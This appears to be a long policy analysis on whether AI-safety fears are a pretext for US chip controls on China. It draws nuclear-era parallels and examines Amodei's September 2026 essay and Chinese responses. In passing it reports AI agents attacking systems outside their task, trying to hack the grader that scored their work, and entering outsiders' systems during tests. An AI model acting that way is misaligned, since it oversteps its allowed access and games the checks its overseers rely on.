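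Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order. A telegram by Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes Gromyko's call for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any stocks, so only it would have had to destroy weapons. The Soviet position included little about inspection, and in October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned his government that it appeared to oppose verification altogether.

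Each country had proposed a measure that mainly restrained the other. Under the model, both proposals were therefore weak evidence of fear. An American government afraid of nuclear war might well have insisted on controls first because it feared cheating. A government that wanted to keep its monopoly could have made the same offer, since it would stay ahead for years if Moscow agreed and could blame Moscow if it refused.

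The American plan did include a large sacrifice at the end, which chip controls do not. But the sacrifice was conditional, so the expected loss from promising it depended on how likely the United States was to have to make it. In the earlier example, the cap meant a loss of 5. If a government thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other side will accept its terms, promising the cap means an expected loss of 0.25, which even an ambitious state can easily bear. A halt to bomb production during the talks would have been a better test of American intentions. Instead, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch spoke.

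Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the UN General Assembly that October that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, had raised a similar objection in a July letter to the president, complaining that other countries would have to reveal their uranium and give up military research while Washington decided when to share its knowledge. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

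#### What historians make of the motives

Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were. *Truman Foreign Policy*, an essay by a traditionalist, reports that revisionist historians of the Cold War thought the offer "not altogether sincere", but argues that they had proved none of their points. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI and other technologies, and concludes that support for radical schemes of control can be broad but also tenuous and cynical. Truman's government probably contained both sincere and cynical supporters. Stimson's memorandum is good evidence that at least one senior official was sincerely worried, since he wanted to approach Stalin before the United States had secured any controls.

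The evidence about the Soviet side is clearer because historians have Stalin's files. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's account, he and Molotov followed the talks closely, but this doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch's plan and offer a respectable alternative. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

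Molotov's accusation was useful to a government that was secretly building the same weapon, and it fairly described what the plan would have done for some years. But it was poor evidence that the Americans were only pretending to fear a nuclear arms race. That race started anyway and frightened both countries for the next four decades.

### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restrained others more openly. According to *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Graham, 1998), it was meant to limit the nuclear-weapon states to the five that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country that signed had to do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, these countries got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the nuclear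 powers would negotiate about disarmament.

India, which had no bomb but had watched China test one in 1964, became the best-known critic of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its delegate in the Geneva negotiations, V.C. Trivedi, argued that nobody could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons unless all countries stopped producing material for them. The minutes of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee show that he denied asking for compensation and reminded the British that their own delegate had taken this view in 1956. The self-restraint Trivedi asked of the nuclear powers would have given observers some evidence of their motives.

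They did not agree to it, though the United States and Britain offered to open their peaceful nuclear installations to inspection, subject to national security. India's next delegate, M.A. Husain, thought the offer illusory, because a government could hide anything by calling it part of a weapons programme. An offer that easy to evade constrains a government little, so either a fearful or an ambitious nuclear power could have made it.

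Husain also attacked an American proposal to supply other countries with nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, while forbidding them to develop their own. Kumar (2020) reports in *NPT@50* that he called the proposal "atomic apartheid". On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's. India said the treaty's obligations were unbalanced and that it set no time limit for the nuclear powers to stop building weapons.

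#### The private reasons

Indian officials were much less indignant in secret. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), a top-secret note from April of that year, lists India's four public objections: the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from adding to their arsenals, had no real link with disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on countries without weapons. But Husain told his government that its stand on the first point was "purely tactical" and not very convincing, since most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states. He also admitted that there was no scientific distinction between peaceful and military explosions, although India had relied on one in public.

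Two months before the UN vote, Husain wrote as though India had already decided to refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He advised against proposing amendments, because that might imply that India would sign if it got them. A committee of senior officials then decided that India should vote for improvements on disarmament but say that they didn't go far enough. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that India should judge the treaty by its own interests, which included keeping open the option of building a bomb.

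Kumar, writing for an Indian defence institute, concludes from these papers that idealistic language was a cover for pursuing national interest. That contradicts the account Indian governments have usually given. In 1995 the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, was still telling parliament that India's policy was "consistent and principled", according to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1995). *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) describes a dual strategy of developing weapons while criticising the rules as discriminatory. India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Singh (1998), then an adviser to the prime minister, defended the 1998 tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, whose title repeats the complaint about discrimination.

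Yet the treaty did discriminate, because it let five countries keep their weapons and banned the rest from having them. That was true whether Indian officials objected on principle or for tactical reasons. Husain himself thought the demand for a stronger link with disarmament was justified.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal rules didn't prove that the danger was invented. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, had proposed UN resolutions against their spread in 1960 and 1961. Most of the 95 countries that voted for the treaty in 1968 had no bomb either, and many presumably thought that a world with five nuclear powers was safer than one with twenty. Their support is better evidence that the fear was real than anything the nuclear powers said, because these countries were giving up their own option to build a bomb.

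Husain's note also records that both superpowers privately told his government they had to keep their lead over China for as long as it went on developing nuclear weapons and threatening India and others. They were using fear of China, the country American chip controls are aimed at today, to explain why they would not limit their own arsenals.

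## The reply that a lead over China buys time for safety

The third step of the pretext argument was that someone truly afraid of AI would restrain himself. Many people who fear AI and support chip controls disagree. They think a frightened person would first hold back the rival he trusts least, and slow down himself once he was safely ahead. Amodei's September essay relies on the same reasoning, which has four premises:

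1. Stopping alone does not remove the danger, because others carry on.
2. Fewer developers at the frontier means fewer chances of a disaster.
3. A country with a lead can spend it later, by slowing down while it makes its systems safe.
4. An authoritarian state in the lead would itself be a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper proposing a lead of 12 to 24 months, is the fullest statement of the case by an AI company. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will rush out new models with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead. In its preferred scenario, China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules.

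In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding disputes seven of the paper's assumptions and compares the company's confidence to religious dogma. Some of his objections are about safety, and others are about the Chinese state.

### If one developer stops alone

Anthropic used the first premise to explain why it dropped its rule about pausing, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

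That is a reasonable worry for a single company, but it gives Anthropic little reason to single out China. If Anthropic stopped now, OpenAI and Google would keep developing frontier models. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, as the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). The premise applies better to the American government, which could bind all three American companies by law, leaving only foreign developers to worry about.

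Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up by smuggling or renting American chips and by distilling American models. That explanation also weakens the premise, because if they learn that much from American models, an American pause would leave them with less to copy and slow them down too. Qi makes the related point that stronger American models have given Chinese developers something better to learn from.

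Ding calls the dependence on distillation one of the paper's unfounded assumptions. But Ding mostly replies that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, is the wrong company to complain.

### Fewer developers at the frontier

The number of developers matters because each one can make a fatal mistake. If every frontier developer independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 6% with three developers and about 18% with ten. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post by a supporter of the controls, makes the argument without numbers and compares limiting the number of developers to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

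Chip controls probably do not reduce the number of developers very much. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that after four years of controls, America has three frontier companies and China has a changing group of dozens of strong ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with chip controls. People can also use a powerful model without training one. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average.

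The risk per developer may also change with the number of competitors. Ding cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which racing developers can gain speed by neglecting safety. When each team knows only its own ability, extra teams make the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but safer at high ones. Ding therefore doubts that a large American lead would make the world safer.

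Even if fewer developers are better, someone has to choose which ones. The same reasoning would also support closing one of the three American companies, which are nearer to the dangerous capabilities than any Chinese laboratory. Silicon Ranch admits that people who agree on keeping powerful AI in few hands cannot agree on whose. It also judged the models of the time to be well below the dangerous level, and would have let Chinese companies rent American computing power under some monitoring. In November 2026 Washington made such renting harder, so its policy is now stricter than this safety argument requires.

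### How large is the lead?

A lead has to be long enough to be useful and clear enough to measure. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Chinese publications have preferred percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports one from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a similar one. The analyst Dan Wang gives a recent estimate of the lead in months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

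| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average (between 4 and 14) |
| Caixin Global, April 2026 | Performance of the top models | 2.7% |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Steps completed in a simulated 32-step cyberattack | 28.5 steps against Kimi K3's 17 |
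| China Daily, October 2026 | Performance of the top models | About 3%, "the lowest on record" |
| Hoover Institution, November 2026 | Leading laboratories | 6 to 9 months |
| Qi, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | 65 points against 47 |

Estimates of a 3% gap and an eight-month gap can both be correct. If the best models all get most of a test's questions right, a small difference in their scores may represent many months of work.

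How large the American lead appears depends on the test. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that the new Chinese model had "all but erased" the lead, after it beat American models at designing web pages and apps. The same month, the British and American testers found it far behind at hacking. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning problems, real software engineering and more unpublished questions to its index. According to Qi, the best Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and ranks twelfth under the new one.

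In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that even on a fixed test, the estimated gap can change by months depending on how it is measured. Suppose American models scored 50 in January and 56 in July, and a Chinese model scores 53 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind counting from the January model, which it has beaten, but five months behind counting from the July model, which it hasn't matched. A smooth line through the American scores reaches 53 in April, which gives a gap of eight months.

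American companies have a much clearer lead in compute. Dan Wang says they have about seven times China's capacity and that the gap is still widening. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an earlier essay by another supporter of chip controls, put the figure at ten times and estimated that this amounted to a lead of one or two years. The lead in models is shorter by most measures, probably because Chinese companies also benefit from smuggled and rented chips, distillation and good engineering.

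The controls do seem to protect this advantage. Astral Codex Ten cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much with it. The ratio would fall to about two if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

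### Do the controls push China to make its own chips?

The usual objection is that the controls will eventually end America's advantage by giving China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Ding also expects suppliers to reorganise so that later controls cannot affect them.

China has made progress with its own AI chips. Huawei uses its chips to run an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

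But Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, the 2028 gaps imply that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Dan Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

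It is also unclear how much of the progress the controls caused. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before 2022, and Astral Codex Ten argues that China would pursue independence no matter what America sold it.

The objection therefore depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If that happens by 2028, a stronger Chinese chip industry in the late 2030s would come too late to matter. If it takes decades, the controls may have gained a few years of advantage but created a permanent competitor. Ding thinks the longer timescale is more likely. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper now gives 2028. Someone who sincerely believes in the short timescale has good reason to support the controls, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

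### When would anyone spend the lead?

The claim that America can use its lead to be more cautious later is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody is required to slow down. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic names no date, level of capability or size of lead at which American companies should do so. It says the contest with China has no finish line, and in its preferred scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028, though it would be shrinking if America were using it to slow down.

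Anthropic expects the lead to grow partly because AI models will increasingly help build their successors. Three weeks later, Favaro and Clark warned that this process could end with humans losing control. Qi cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because the company uses AI heavily in its own research. If America widens its lead by automating AI research, it speeds up the process that the lead was supposed to give it time to make safe.

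A lead can give American companies useful time for safety work. If they are eight months ahead and stop completely, Chinese companies will need eight months to catch up. If they slow to half the Chinese pace instead, it will take 16 months. Stopping or slowing only until the rival is about to catch up would be a lead-preserving slowdown.

Milder forms of caution cost little. An Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 times. The essay supports both chip controls and safety rules, and by its estimate, competition with China is a weak excuse for a government to adopt only the controls.

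The record so far is not encouraging. The gap measured by Epoch AI has reached 14 months at its widest since 2023, which is within the range that Anthropic wants for 2028, but no leading American company paused. A defender can fairly reply that models were not yet dangerous enough to justify a pause. The change to Anthropic's own policy is harder to dismiss. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders concluded the company had broken its commitments and would do nothing for safety that much interfered with its business plans. Anthropic can also revise the policy again. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0.

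### When the Chinese state is the danger

Some supporters of the controls would want America to lead even if AI could never escape human control. Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. It cites the use of facial recognition in Xinjiang, and imagines the Chinese government getting a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos Preview first. Astral Codex Ten says that people who appreciate what superintelligence could do are naturally reluctant to let dictators have it.

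Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a serious concern but doubts that Chinese parity would spread authoritarianism around the world. Ding thinks this fear repeats, in reverse, the mistaken expectation that the internet would spread democracy. Anthropic says an army could put a new AI capability to use within weeks, but Ding found that electricity took decades to change armies. China would not necessarily adopt AI faster than the United States either, since its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. Ding partly accepts the Mythos example, because Chinese rules might require a company to report software flaws to the government, though it isn't clear whom the rules cover.

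The historical comparisons are good evidence against a sudden change in the balance of power if AI spreads like earlier technologies. Ding says much less about whether AI will speed up its own development, and relies there mainly on one OpenAI experiment with three engineers.

Whether or not it is justified, this fear is of the Chinese government, not of the technology. Someone who holds it may sincerely want to contain China, and Anthropic says openly that it does, so the word "pretext" fits badly. But a Chinese official will hardly be reassured to read that his own government is the catastrophe. The DeepSeek researcher who compared Anthropic to Hitler with an atomic bomb had the same fear about the other side.

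### The security dilemma

Fears like these can reinforce each other even if neither side wants a conflict. In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another less safe, the second country responds, and both may end up worse off. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is most severe when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones and attack is easier than defence.

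Frontier AI clearly meets the first of these conditions. Using Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. An attacker could have used the same bugs to break in. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier than defence. Ding, who has studied the Firefox results, is not convinced that it does.

Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said of Mythos that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The company treats the remark as a sign that protecting the American lead is urgent. The remark also shows how that lead looks to people in China, who can be expected to want comparable capabilities.

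Critics expect this reaction to damage cooperation on safety. Ding thinks tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate, especially if a future agreement depends on devices inside the chips to verify what the chips are doing. Silicon Ranch answers that different organisations can handle the controls and the cooperation, and that some joint safety work has succeeded while the controls were in force.

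Anthropic goes further and expects a large lead to make China more cooperative. The early nuclear age is a bad precedent for that, because the American monopoly on the bomb made Stalin hurry to build his own.

### What an observer in Beijing can learn from it

The lead-time argument refutes the strict form of the third step, that everyone who truly fears AI would restrain themselves first. A person can consistently believe all four premises, and would then want chip controls before any limits at home.

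But as the signalling model showed, an observer in Beijing cannot tell from the controls whether Washington holds these beliefs. The United States used export controls to gain "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union during the Cold War, long before governments worried about losing control of AI, according to a book by Mario Daniels and John Krige discussed in Phenomenal World. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* adds that Washington now negotiates over its controls in trade deals, which risks their credibility. Anthropic made its own motives harder to judge by publishing its paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out.

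A public commitment about when to use the lead for safety would better distinguish a fearful state from an ambitious one. Congress could require American companies to slow down once they were 12 months ahead, or once a model could carry out most AI research without people. A fearful state would lose little, since it wanted the lead so that it could slow down, while an ambitious state would give up part of what it wanted.

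The condition would have to be likely to be met, unlike the one attached to Baruch's promise to give up the bomb, and a law would be more convincing than a company's policy. The two governments would also have to agree on a test in advance, because a new version of an index can suddenly turn a small measured lead into a large one. A promise about 2028 is easy to make in 2026, so a short slowdown now, while American companies are six to nine months ahead, would be better evidence than any promise.

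## A test case: the September 2026 call to slow AI and keep chips from China

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that American companies use part of their lead to make AI safe. In the same essay he asked the US government to lengthen that lead by blocking sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The slowdown proposal was a cover for the chip controls if the pretext charge is right, but the same fear could also have led him to propose both. The essay is a good test of the charge because one person wrote all of it, so a critic who cites it can't be mixing up a scientist's safety concerns with an official's hawkish views.

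### What prompted the essay

In January, Amodei still thought a slowdown was essentially impossible, because autocracies would keep going if democracies slowed down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that view and treats the September text as a change of course.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet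 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Both dangers came from American laboratories. Amodei warned against treating the break-in as OpenAI's failure alone. On 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests, Chen (2026) reported for Global Times in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Someone inventing a danger to restrain China would be unlikely to choose these examples.

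Amodei also had a reason unrelated to China to publish that week. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". The post drew 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). An essay promising more caution was an obvious way for Anthropic's head to respond.

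### Whom each clause binds

Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving safety work enough time to keep up, without halting training. He set out three steps and attached several conditions about China. An ambitious actor here could be a government that wants power or a company that wants profit, and the two would favour some different clauses.

| Clause | Whom it binds | Would an ambitious actor propose it too? |
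|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, at once | Anthropic | Perhaps; the cost is modest and the publicity good |
| The same at other frontier companies, by law | Anthropic's competitors | A company might; a government in a hurry would not |
| Common safety standards and speed limits among democracies | American companies, almost alone | A leading company might; a government in a hurry would not |
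| Coordination with China | Both countries, if they ever agree | Yes; proposing it costs nothing |
| No slowdown longer than the American lead | Nobody; it limits the restraint | Yes |
| No advanced chips or chipmaking machines for China | Chinese companies; Nvidia and toolmakers lose sales | Yes |
| Action against smuggling and rented computing power | Chinese companies, foreign data centres | Yes |
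| Crackdown on distillation | Chinese developers | Yes, especially a company that sells expensive models |
| Better protection against theft of models | The AI companies, which pay for it | Yes; every owner wants to keep thieves out |

#### Evaluators

In the first step, each company would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic has since begun it.

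Puel describes it as the first time a laboratory had promised to act alone, though only modestly. That overlooks Anthropic's earlier promise to pause, which it dropped in February. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank.

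Letting in evaluators is therefore only weak evidence of fear. Suppose that 60% of fearful company heads would do it, compared with 40% of ambitious ones. An observer who began with a 30% chance that Amodei was fearful would then move to 39%. These rates, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, but the evaluators would have to burden Anthropic much more to settle the question.

#### Speed limits among democracies

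In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This step is the hardest to explain as a pretext for containing China, because nearly all the frontier companies in democracies are American, and a government that only wanted to hold China back would gain nothing from such an agreement.

A company might gain from such a call. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and a leader may like a rule that makes overtaking harder. But if AI has begun to speed up its own development, the leader also has the most to gain from continuing at full speed. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

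However, Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break competition law. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours, but President Trump dismissed it the next day.

#### Coordination with China

Amodei wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard compliance would be to check. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". A Chinese-language report by Radio France Internationale says he took the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model.

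#### The lead as a limit

Amodei said American companies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that were not slowing down would pull ahead.

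Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the reasons more fully. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. He argued that Chinese projects would either risk losing control of their AI or, if they kept control, be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei hoped a slowdown would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By Dan Wang's estimate, the American lead is six to nine months, so companies that slowed down without China could gain nine months at most. To get the full year or two, they would need either Chinese participation or a longer lead. A sincere person who accepted this limit would therefore have a reason to ask for both, as Amodei did.

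But much of the restrictions' benefit might come too late for the danger he described as most urgent. People's Daily Online quotes him as expecting them to widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", while the swarm he feared was six to twelve months away.

#### Chips, rented computing power and distillation

The remaining clauses would mostly restrain China. Stan reports that Amodei asked for a ban on selling China powerful chips or chipmaking machines, and for action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries". Under the signalling model, these requests are almost no evidence of what he fears.

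They were also the easiest for a government to adopt on their own. In November the Commerce Department restricted rented computing power, while Amodei was still outlining a possible law on speed limits for American companies. His outline appears in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he summarizes his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so the combination was deliberate.

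### The Chinese response, day by day

The commerce ministry's remark about "technological hegemony" came three days before the essay, though Stan presents it as a reply. On 9 September a ministry spokesperson was responding to American agencies that had just accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation", but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI.

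In the fuller text of the statement published by China News Service, the spokesperson complained about American AI companies that write sweeping regional bans into their user agreements. The spokesperson named no company, though Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers fits the description. The alleged pretext was theft, as in the ministry's July statement, rather than the danger of AI.

The first real reply came from Global Times on Sunday, 13 September. The Chinese text is available in a repost by 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" disguised as a rational appeal for safety. It described a plan to strangle China's supplies first and negotiate a conditional joint slowdown later. It listed the chip ban, the crackdown on distillation and the protection of models against theft, and accused Amodei of wanting to preserve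 an American monopoly.

The same writers acknowledged that AI had brought a real danger of losing control, which they called a problem for all humanity. They thought cutting China out would make that danger worse.

Also on Sunday, three Chinese experts spoke to Global Times for an article that People's Daily Online carried the next day. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, found the essay contradictory because Amodei admitted needing China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that if the public believes AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. He added that people should take the long-term risks seriously. The third expert, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, gave the commercial explanation reported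 earlier.

On Monday a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, about the essay. He answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. News reports generally presented this as a rejection of the slowdown. But in the remarks they quote, Guo did not mention slowing down or specify whether the fearmongering was about AI or about China. Chen's report in Global Times connects the remark with Amodei's claims about a Chinese lead.

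The same report quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". This version of the charge, which is about freezing the present ranking, fits Amodei's limit well.

#### Hu Xijin's cage

That Monday, Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times and one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, published his own view in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), accusing Amodei of turning the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. But he also says he believes Amodei wants to remove the risks. In Hu's account, alarming behavior by agents inside Anthropic's and OpenAI's laboratories forced Amodei to speak up, and Amodei then used the occasion to deal with cheap Chinese competition as well, which Hu calls shooting two birds with one arrow.

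Hu is as hostile to Amodei as anyone quoted here, yet he rejects the claim that the fear of AI is invented. He objects to the second aim, keeping chips from China. He also argues that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, not the other way round, so Chinese readers should ask how Washington might use a slowdown, whatever Amodei intended.

#### One aim on both sides?

By Wednesday, 16 September, leading American politicians had publicly opposed a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. For *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the Global Times reporter Qi Xijia (2026) asked three experts about the dispute. They thought both sides wanted to contain China.

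Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said officials wanted to uphold American hegemony and companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. He predicted no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, at a research institute under the commerce ministry, blamed an American habit of expecting others to behave as Americans would.

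They were right that Johnson, Bessent and Amodei all want the United States to stay ahead. But that shared aim can't explain their disagreement over whether American companies should accept limits, on which Johnson and Amodei hold opposite positions. If arguments for and against a slowdown both count as signs of containment, an American's opinion on the subject is no evidence either way. Ma's prediction is more useful, because the companies' later behaviour can prove it wrong.

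### What the critics left out

The Chinese critics described the China clauses accurately. Amodei asked for the restrictions they listed, said he wanted a wider lead, and put conditions on cooperation. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China.

But the editorial, Hu's column and the reports by Chen and Qi all leave out the evaluators, the one thing Anthropic promised to do by itself, so their readers would not learn that it had already committed to anything. All four report the call for a slowdown but say little about how it would bind American companies. These omissions matter because the evaluators and the speed limits help show whether the call came from fear or ambition. A critic who thought the evaluators were too weak to matter could have said so, as Karpf did.

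The editorial also exaggerates when it accuses Amodei of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI, because it has just described his plan to negotiate with China.

### Western readings

Several Western critics shared the Chinese suspicions. In June, The Decoder had compared an essay by Amodei to a "Cold War playbook", three months before Global Times used the phrase. Karpf said that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Global Times quoted approvingly, saw the essay as an argument for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

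Shultz welcomed the evaluators and was glad that Amodei had got rival company heads talking about coordination, but he objected to the passages on China. He found no evidence in the essay for its assumption that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of AI. Two days after Amodei published, TC260 issued a framework that repeatedly raises that concern. Shultz also disputed the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own account of Hugging Face.

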